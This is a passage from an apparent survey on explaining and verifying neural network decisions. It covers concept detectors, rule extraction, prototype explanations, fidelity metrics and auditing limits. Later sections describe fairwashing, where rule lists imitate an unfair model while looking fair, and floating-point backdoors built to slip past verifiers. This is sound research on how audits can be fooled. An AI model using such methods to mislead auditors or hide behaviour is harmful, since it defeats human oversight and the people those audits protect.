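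A detector can also miss most of its concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examines sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal state into many units, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each unit would stand for one concept, such as "starts with b". In one common type of autoencoder, with fewer than about 50 units active at a time, the units that best matched a letter were active on only 9% to 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. No other unit covered the rest. A rule that used such a unit to mean "starts with b" would be wrong about at least 30% of the tokens that start with b.

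### Concept layers

In 2021, Barbiero and colleagues designed networks that use concepts from the start. For images, a ResNet10 network first scores each picture between 0 and 1 for every concept on a human-labelled list. A second network then predicts the class from these scores.

The design pushes the second network to use few concepts. It measures each concept's relevance by the total size of the weights leaving it, and converts these totals into shares α₁, α₂, … that add up to 1. Training then minimises the usual prediction error plus a multiple of the entropy,

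−(α₁ log α₁ + α₂ log α₂ + …),

which is zero when one concept has the whole share and highest when all the shares are equal. After training, a program drops every concept with less than half the relevance of the top one and rounds the remaining scores to true or false. Each sample that the network puts in the class gives one term, and "or" joins the terms.

| Task | Network's accuracy | Fidelity of the rules |
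|---|---|---|
| Survival after intensive care | 79.1% | 79.1% |
| Electoral democracy or not | 94.5% | 90.9% |
| Odd or even handwritten digit | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Bird species (200 classes) | 93.0% | 99.9% |

These tests use held-out samples and don't guarantee agreement on other inputs. Rounding is one source of error. Scores of (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9) both become "not the first concept, but the second", so a rule must treat them alike even if the network doesn't. The bird figure may also overstate the agreement. If the test counts agreement one species at a time, a formula that never applied would agree with the network on about 99.5% of images.

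For the digits, the method found the correct rule, that a digit is odd if it is a 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. This rule accurately describes the second network, but it doesn't describe ResNet10, where the difficult step of recognising each digit happens.

### NeuroLogic: rules over neurons

Most networks have no concept layer. Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, therefore look for neurons in an ordinary network that already mark a class. They score a neuron by its purity at a threshold t:

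purity(t) = share of the class's inputs at or above t + share of other inputs below t.

A neuron that reaches the threshold on 90% of sad posts and stays below it on 80% of other posts has a purity of 1.7. A perfect detector scores 2, and a useless one scores 1. The method keeps the purest neurons for each class and treats "at or above the threshold" as a literal. Every pattern of these literals that occurs in the class becomes a term. A decision tree then shortens the resulting DNF.

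On four small benchmarks that ECLAIRE's developers also used, NeuroLogic's rules had between 90.3% and 92.7% fidelity with about 4 to 11 terms. ECLAIRE had broadly similar fidelity but needed many more rules. A third method, CGXplain, had higher fidelity than NeuroLogic on three of the four benchmarks, with a similar number of terms or fewer, though its terms were longer on average.

The larger test used DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters, to sort Twitter posts into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. Rules over neurons in the first of its six layers were 38.9% accurate. Accuracy rose with each layer and reached 80.58% in the last, compared with 80.59% for the model. These similar scores don't show that the rules match the model's predictions, because each misclassifies about 19% of posts, and they would disagree on about 39% if their errors fell on different posts. The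 rules also leave most of the model's computation unexplained, since nearly all of it happens before the last layer's neurons produce their outputs.

Geng and colleagues translate the neurons into words by masking a word and checking whether a term that was true becomes false. The main term for sadness responds to words such as "the" and "i" in the first layer, and to "sad", "lost" and "depression" in the last. Finding sad posts with the resulting word list gives an F1 score of 0.499, compared with 0.297 for an existing dictionary of emotion words. The score is still low enough to suggest that the word list loses much of what the neurons detect. All of this evidence comes from samples rather than proofs.

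### Prototype networks

A prototype network compares patches of an image with patches from its training images, called prototypes, and adds up weighted similarity scores for each class. ProtoPNet, the original design, explains a decision by showing the most similar prototypes.

Soria and colleagues give an example in which this misleads. A network has five prototypes and distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins:

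| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The scores are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network predicts "royal", and the top prototype gives the explanation "it has a royal beak". But if the first two similarities were 6 and 7, the emperor score would be 137 and the network would predict "emperor", even though the royal beak would still be the top prototype.

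An abductive latent explanation lists enough similarities to guarantee the prediction. Here two are enough: royal beak at 8 and neck patch at 3. Every other similarity must then lie between 0 and 3, so in the worst case royal scores 95 and emperor 81. The neck patch is evidence for the wrong class, but the explanation includes it because its value caps all the unlisted similarities.

Other versions list similarities for particular patches and use geometry to bound the remaining similarities. For example, if a patch is 2 units from one prototype, and that prototype is 5 units from a second, the patch must be between 3 and 7 units from the second. These calculations don't require a solver because they start from the output of the image encoder, the large network that turns pixels into internal representations of patches.

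The guarantee is proved for every image whose internal representation meets the stated conditions, but it doesn't identify those images. Names such as "royal beak" aren't part of the network, which has only patches from training images. Soria and colleagues added the names to make the example readable.

The first version covered networks that measure similarity by ordinary distance. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) later proved similar bounds for networks that use angles, Gaussian distributions or shares of a fixed total. In PIP-Net, for example, the similarities for each patch add up to 1, so if the explanation lists prototypes that account for 0.9 of a patch, no other prototype can exceed 0.1 there.

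The table shows the average number of prototypes in explanations that list the most similar ones until they guarantee the class.

| Network | Flowers | Pets | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 199 | 99 | 314 |
| PIP-Net | 135 | 131 | 18 |
| Gaussian | 257 | 63 | 95 |

Using PIP-Net's sparse weights reduces its average explanation length to 103 for flowers and 30 for pets. Explanations that list patches can be far longer, averaging 10,438 patch-prototype pairs for one angle-based network on flowers. Most of these explanations are too long for a person to read, even when they come with a proof. On the bird images, listing the top prototypes took about two seconds or less, but the patch-based methods timed out on the angle-based and Gaussian networks.

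### Erasing concepts from a vision model

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, use ordinary words as features, without training a new classifier. They rely on CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as lists of numbers, called embeddings, in the same space. To test the effect of a concept such as "forest", the method works as follows:

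1. Average CLIP's embeddings of captions such as "a photo of a forest" to get a direction for the concept.
2. Convert the vision model's embedding of an image into CLIP's space with a linear map.
3. Change the embedding as little as possible so that it has no component in the direction of "forest", while its components for the other concepts stay the same.
4. Convert the result back and let the vision model's last layer classify it.

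Here, an AXp is a minimal set of concepts that, if kept, preserves the predicted class no matter which other concepts the method erases. A CXp is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the class. For one image of a deer, {forest} is an AXp. Unlike a standard AXp, it covers only edited versions of that image's embedding, so it doesn't imply that the model classifies every image of a forest as a deer.

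With 300 concepts, an AXp of ten leaves 2^290 combinations of the other concepts to check. Canizales and colleagues check only the one in which all 290 are erased. This is enough if the model is monotone, meaning that restoring a concept never moves the decision away from the original class. They tested this assumption by restoring up to ten random concepts, one at a time. The class stayed the same in 52.5% to 99.1% of tests, depending on the model and the kind of image. Because the assumption sometimes failed, these AXps are supported by samples but not proven.

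The CXps are more reliable because they rest on an observed class change. Canizales and colleagues prove that checking a single combination is enough to define a CXp, even without monotonicity. But two of their three algorithms shrink a CXp by dropping one concept at a time, which can miss a smaller one if the model isn't monotone.

The models explained were CLIP itself, ResNet18 and VGG19, applied to photographs of animals and vehicles and to satellite images. In each of the four main cases, such as cars that ResNet18 classified correctly, with at least one erasure method, five or fewer explanations covered all the images whose class changed when the method erased the entire vocabulary. For CLIP with 150 concepts, up to a quarter of the images can keep their class after this erasure, so the last layer evidently uses information that the words don't capture.

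Erasure is also imperfect. In one check, erasing "wheels" lowered a separate detector's score for wheels only from 0.92 to 0.79. Erasing the unrelated concept "ears" lowered the wheels score to 0.84, a drop more than half as large. For VGG19, converting an embedding to CLIP's space and back, without erasing anything, reduced the score for "horns" from 0.99 to 0.44.

This makes strange explanations hard to interpret. One AXp for recognising annual crops in satellite images is {fairy}. The model may rely on an irrelevant pattern, or CLIP's direction for "fairy" may respond to something else in the fields. VGG19's explanations contain the most irrelevant concepts, and Canizales and colleagues suggest this may be because the linear maps work less well for that model.

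### Rules for parts of language models

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) wrote rules for units inside GPT-2 small, an early language model. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each attention head, a component that draws on earlier tokens to process the current one. They then used the model's weights to find which pairs of tokens should activate each unit.

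The simplest rules are "skip-grams". For example, one unit becomes active at "then" if "If" appeared earlier. A unit's full description joins such rules with "or", which makes it a DNF with two literals per term. About 100 of these rules describe a majority of the units well, but the descriptions get worse in later layers.

The rules for some units need a negated literal. One unit activates when "com" follows "://", as in a web address, but the word "twitter" suppresses it. Depending on the layer, 5% to 25% of the examples that match a skip-gram also contain something that suppresses the unit. Other units respond to how often a word such as "games" occurs, which skip-grams can't express.

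For each unit, Friedman and colleagues compared the 100 text passages that activated it most with 100 random passages that didn't activate it, and kept half for the final test. This sample leaves out weak activations and makes active cases unusually common. Suppose a rule finds every active case and also applies to 5% of the inactive ones. Its precision is about 95% when the two groups are equally large, but only about 17% if the unit is active 1% of the time. The evidence for the rules therefore comes from a favourable sample and doesn't prove them. The rules also predict when a unit is active, not what GPT-2 writes, so the test doesn't measure how much of its output they cover.

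*Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (2026) starts from the output, looking for neurons whose removal changes a model's answer. It then attaches rules to these neurons that describe the relevant prompts. In an arithmetic test, the neurons it found covered 100% of the problems that the language model GPT-J had solved, but those were only about 2% of the dataset. The coverage figure is a test result on those prompts, and it measures the effect of the neurons rather than the accuracy of the rules.

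*How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate* (2026) attempts to convert whole networks, including GPT-2, into logic circuits. It groups the internal states of tokens into a fixed number of categories and learns rules of at most six literals about these categories. It selects rules by their precision and frequency on sample data, which doesn't prove they hold for other text. The last step sums numerical votes, so the final result isn't a DNF.

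## What does a high fidelity score leave out?

Suppose a bank's model approves 97% of applicants and refuses 3%. The rule "always approve" has 97% fidelity, but it is wrong about every refusal, so it can't explain any of them.

### Fidelity by class and by region

"Always approve" agrees with the model on 100% of approvals and 0% of refusals. Another rule set might find two of every three refusals but also refuse two applicants in every hundred whom the model approves. Like "always approve", it would disagree with the model on three applicants in every hundred, so both have 97% fidelity. A refused applicant would learn much more from the second rule set, but the difference shows only when fidelity is reported separately for approvals and refusals.

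Errors can also concentrate in one region of the feature space. If 3% of applicants are over 70 and the model judges them by different criteria, a surrogate can disagree with the model on all of them and still reach 97% fidelity. The terms of a DNF are natural regions to report on, so a developer can give the precision of each term and of the default class where no term applies.

### The inputs behind the score

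A report of a fidelity score should also describe the inputs used to measure it. Wurm (2025) notes in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that the rule-extraction literature often uses "fidelity" to mean agreement with the training data rather than with the network.

High fidelity on test data is evidence of high fidelity only on similar inputs. Suppose students make up 1% of a bank's past applicants, and a surrogate disagrees with the bank's model on every student but agrees with it on everyone else. Its fidelity is 99%. If the bank starts advertising at universities and students become 30% of applicants, fidelity falls to 70%, although neither the model nor the surrogate has changed.

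Publishing a rule can change the inputs the model receives. For example, the loan tree trained on incomplete records gave the rule "if steady income, then approve". People with high debt who read this rule may find steady work and apply, but the model refuses them unless they also have a guarantor and collateral.

### Consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, split faithfulness into two properties. For an input x and a random input x′ from a stated distribution:

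consistency = P(f(x′) = f(x), given that x′ receives the same explanation as x);
sufficiency = P(f(x′) = f(x), given that the explanation of x is true of x′).

An explainer can be consistent without giving sufficient explanations. Suppose the bank tells every approved applicant "you are an adult" and every refused applicant "you filled in the form". Everyone with the same explanation has the same decision, so consistency is 100%. But both statements are true of all applicants, so neither is sufficient for the decision it explains. If all 16 combinations of features in the loan model are equally likely, the average sufficiency is (7/16)² + (9/16)², or about 51%.

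Consistency therefore shows only that the decision can be inferred from the explanation. SHAP has perfect consistency because its feature scores and a fixed constant add up to the model's output, so identical explanations imply identical outputs. Sufficiency is the stricter test for a rule, and for Anchors it is the same as precision. An abductive explanation (AXp), stated with its feature values, scores 100% on both consistency and sufficiency for any distribution over the inputs its guarantee covers.

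An example from Dasgupta and colleagues shows the difference between consistency and sufficiency on real data. With a low precision threshold, Anchors gave the same rule to 2,364 people in the adult income test data. The model predicted a low income for all of them, so the rule's consistency was 100%. But the rule was true of 7,438 people, and the model predicted a high income for 389 of those, so its sufficiency was about 95%.

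Averages of these measures can hide poor results for a rare class, just as fidelity can. If a surrogate gives "always approve" as the explanation for everyone in the bank with 3% refusals, its sufficiency is 97% for approved applicants and 3% for refused ones. The average is 0.97² + 0.03², or about 94%.

Both measures also depend on the population the inputs come from. Dasgupta and colleagues split the Adult dataset into two populations with different shares of high earners and compared the consistency of four explainers on each. Anchors scored highest on one population (0.93) and SHAP on the other (0.89).

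Estimating consistency and sufficiency from samples requires explanations that recur. In a test on film reviews, one explainer highlighted every word. No two reviews had the same explanation, so both estimates were 0, although the true values were 1. In another test, a decision tree with 2,048 leaves served as both model and explanation, so the true scores were 100%, but the estimate took about 4,300 samples to reach 90%. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that if an explainer never gives the same explanation twice, samples may not be enough to distinguish perfect sufficiency from 50%.

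### Fairwashing

A company can exploit the gap between high fidelity and exact agreement. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, wrote a program that searches for a rule list that imitates an unfair model but looks fairer. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of people who get the favourable prediction. The program looks for rule lists that minimise

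(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules.

A larger β puts more weight on looking fair. The program produces 50 rule lists for each setting, and the company can choose whichever suits it.

The models were random forests, one trained on the adult income data and the other on records of whether offenders in Florida reoffended. Aïvodji and colleagues kept the rule lists with at most half the model's unfairness and chose the one with the highest fidelity:

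| Dataset | Groups | Model's gap | Rule list's gap | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | women and men | 13 points | 5.8 points | 90.8% |
| Recidivism | Black and white people | 17 points | 8.0 points | 74.8% |

They also ran a tool that ranks features by their influence on a model's output. Sex ranked second for the income model but last for its rule list. For recidivism, race ranked fifth for the model and 13th for its surrogate. The recidivism result is weaker evidence, because an auditor might well reject a surrogate that gets a quarter of the decisions wrong.

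The attack works because a surrogate can hide a gap by changing only a few decisions. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for loans, and the model approves 300 men and 200 women. A surrogate that approves 50 fewer men and 50 more women shows no gap, yet it agrees with the model on 95% of applicants. Even fewer changes are needed when the disadvantaged group is small. If that group makes up 10% of applicants, a surrogate can close a 30-point gap by changing 3% of all decisions. The rule "always approve" also shows no gap.

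The 2019 experiments also covered individual complaints. For each of 2,634 women with an unfavourable prediction, the program found a rule list that gave the same prediction and had no gap among similar people. The list had to match the model only on the woman who complained, so even a list that predicts a low income for everyone would pass.

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that an auditor often can't expose a misleading explanation by testing it on people other than those the company prepared it for. They used four datasets, four types of model and four measures of unfairness. Surrogates with less than half the model's unfairness had fidelity above 92% on adult income, 96% on bank marketing, 81% on recidivism and 90% on credit default. These figures are for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, but the experiments also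 included rule lists and decision trees. The credit result is weak evidence because the models' unfairness was only 1 to 4 points before it was halved.

The surrogates showed similar fidelity and unfairness on people the attacker hadn't seen. Some also closely matched other models' decisions. One had 95% fidelity to a neural network trained on the income data, and between 93% and 95% to three other types of model, probably because models trained on the same data make many of the same decisions. A company could therefore update its model and keep the misleading explanation.

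Aïvodji and colleagues suggest calculating the range of unfairness among all surrogates above a given fidelity. If the range is wide, a surrogate that looks fair is weak evidence that the model is fair. They also suggest looking for subgroups where fidelity is unusually low. Reporting fidelity by group helps because the surrogate's gap can differ from the model's by at most the sum of the disagreement rates in the two groups. With 1% disagreement in each group, the surrogate can understate the model's gap by at most two percentage points.

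An auditor who has the model's decisions and knows each person's group can calculate this kind of gap without a surrogate. The attack works best on people who see only the explanation. A formula that matches the model on every input must have the same gap as the model.

### Auditing explanations from outside

People who distrust a company's explanations could pool the decisions and explanations they received and check whether they are consistent. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many people this would take. In their framework, each explanation consists of a region around the input and a simple classifier that should match the model there. An anchor, for example, is a box in which the model should nearly always give the same class. The auditor sees a random sample of inputs, with the model's decision and explanation for each, and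 estimates how many explanations are wrong too often within their own regions.

The number of inputs an auditor needs depends mainly on locality, the share of the population inside the smallest region. If locality is λ, the auditor may need a sample size roughly proportional to 1/λ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that with much less data, any auditor's estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time for some model and explainer. They also give a method that needs only about 1/λ inputs, apart from factors that depend on the required accuracy.

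An auditor can test an explanation only on other people it covers. The rule "steady income and low debt" covers a quarter of all applicants if all four combinations of income and debt are equally likely, so a sample of 100 includes about 25 people to test it on. A rule with 30 independent yes/no conditions, each true of half the population, covers about one person in a billion.

Explanations can be this local even for simple models. In one of the paper's examples, the data lie on three concentric spheres, with one class on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer ones. If an explanation of a point on the outer sphere uses a linear classifier inside a ball, it is either wrong on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data in d dimensions. For d = 20, that is less than one point in a billion. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider Anchors auditable on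 tables with few features, but not on images.

Exact explanations have the same problem. An AXp that includes hundreds of pixels may be proven correct, but someone without access to the model will almost never find a second photograph that matches it.

These bounds apply to auditors who can't choose the inputs. An auditor with query access can create inputs that fit a rule and submit them, although some may be unrealistic. *XAudit* (2022) reports more encouraging results for a related task, using explanations to audit the model itself. In its experiments, explanations significantly reduced the average number of queries, though its worst-case results remain pessimistic. It leaves incorrect explanations to future work, whereas Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg assume that the company may be lying. They conclude that the only way forward is a third-party auditor with more access to the model.

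### The cost of checking a rule

An auditor with the network's weights can try to prove a rule instead of sampling. Wurm shows that deciding whether a given rule holds for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. Being in co-NP means that if the rule fails, there is a short proof of this that is quick to check, essentially a counterexample, but there may be no short proof if the rule holds. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in co-NP.

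The hardness proof turns a logical formula into a network whose output can reach 1 exactly when some combination of truth values satisfies the formula. The rule "the output is always below 1" therefore holds exactly when nothing satisfies the formula, and deciding that is a standard co-NP-complete problem. The same result holds for rules about intervals, weighted sums and conditions of the form "at least m of these n conditions hold".

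Checking a complete DNF takes one test per term plus one more. For the loan formula, a solver would look for a rejected applicant who fits the first term, a rejected applicant who fits the second, and an approved applicant who fits neither. If no such applicant exists, the formula is exact. Each search can take exponential time in the worst case, but checking a given formula is still probably easier than finding a smallest explanation, which is a Σ₂ᵖ problem.

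Wurm also considers whether the rules in a set contradict each other and whether they determine the output for every input. Checking either property is co-NP-hard for interval rules, even without comparing the rules with a network. A DNF with a default class needs neither check.

Another of Wurm's theorems shows that if a finite set of such rules allows only one possible function for a ReLU network, that function must be constant. The proof works by changing the network's output slightly in a small region without breaking any rule. The theorem limits exact descriptions of the network's numerical scores, but it doesn't prevent a DNF from matching the decisions of a classifier with yes/no features.

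### Choosing among correct explanations

A proof that an explanation is correct doesn't show why the bank chose it over others. Of the nine applicants the loan model refuses, three have low debt but no steady income, and every AXp for them includes income. Another three have high debt and steady income, and no AXp for them includes income. The last three have high debt and no steady income, so the bank can cite either one. An auditor who counts how many of the nine explanations mention income could therefore find six or only three, depending on the bank's choices, even though all the explanations are correct, minimal and two features long.

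Explanation methods without proofs offer an even wider choice of explanations. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) shows that different algorithms give different counterfactual explanations for the same person in an Australian credit dataset. It argues that providers have an incentive to pick whichever explanation suits them. Users may not be able to tell which to trust. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), practitioners gave reasons for preferring one of two conflicting explanations. Of these reasons, 33% concerned the method's theory or publication date, and 32% were that the explanation matched their intuition better.

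*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* acknowledges that having several explanations can also help users, since a loan applicant who sees all of them can choose the easiest change to make. A regulator could require companies to report every AXp, though some decisions have too many to read. It could instead require them to fix, before any decisions arrive, the order in which the deletion algorithm releases features. An exact formula for the whole model leaves less room for selection, because it must contain every feature that ever changes a decision.

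### Floating-point arithmetic

Most proofs about neural networks treat them as functions of real numbers, but computers run them in floating-point arithmetic, which has limited precision and rounds the result of each operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. In 64-bit arithmetic, the answer is 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both.

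*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses such sums to hide backdoors in a network that reads handwritten digits. One backdoor activates in 32-bit arithmetic, where the network is 0.11% accurate, compared with 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic. Another depends on the order of addition, which can vary with the hardware, the software and the number of images the computer processes at once. On one graphics processor, that network was 98.11% accurate on batches of ten images and 0.11% accurate on single images.

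All eight verifiers tested missed the precision backdoor. They also missed the most difficult backdoor based on the order of addition, although none of the test environments activated it. An explanation that relies on such a verifier could be a true AXp of the real-number network and still fail for the network in use.

Szász and colleagues built these networks to deceive, but Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, also looked at ordinary ones. Murray studied a certifier that guarantees that no input change below a certain size alters the class a network assigns. The certifier's calculations are exact, but it assumes that the network's are too. For three normally trained image networks, Murray found false guarantees only for changes of about two millionths or less. At the usual sizes, 0.14 to 0.3, a search of the test images found none.

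The result was different when Murray altered the weights. Adding a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect afterwards makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic but greatly increases rounding errors. The digit network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and at least 24 of those guarantees were false. On a set of colour photographs, at least 370 guarantees (7.9%) were false.

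Murray then developed a certifier that adds a proven limit on the rounding error. It takes milliseconds per image and rejects all the guarantees that the searches had refuted. It covers one standard model of floating-point arithmetic, and it doesn't produce AXps because it certifies small changes to the whole input rather than sets of features. Szász and colleagues suggest either making the network run the same way every time and having the verifier follow each step, or using fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors are easier to limit. A decision tree with yes/no features doesn't have this problem because it does no arithmetic.

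Researchers can also verify the program code that runs the network, but current tools often fail to finish. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight of them on 912 tasks. In their basic configurations, ESBMC gave 162 correct answers, no wrong ones and 750 inconclusive results, while CBMC gave 371 correct answers and 121 wrong ones. Each of CBMC's wrong answers rejected a property that holds.
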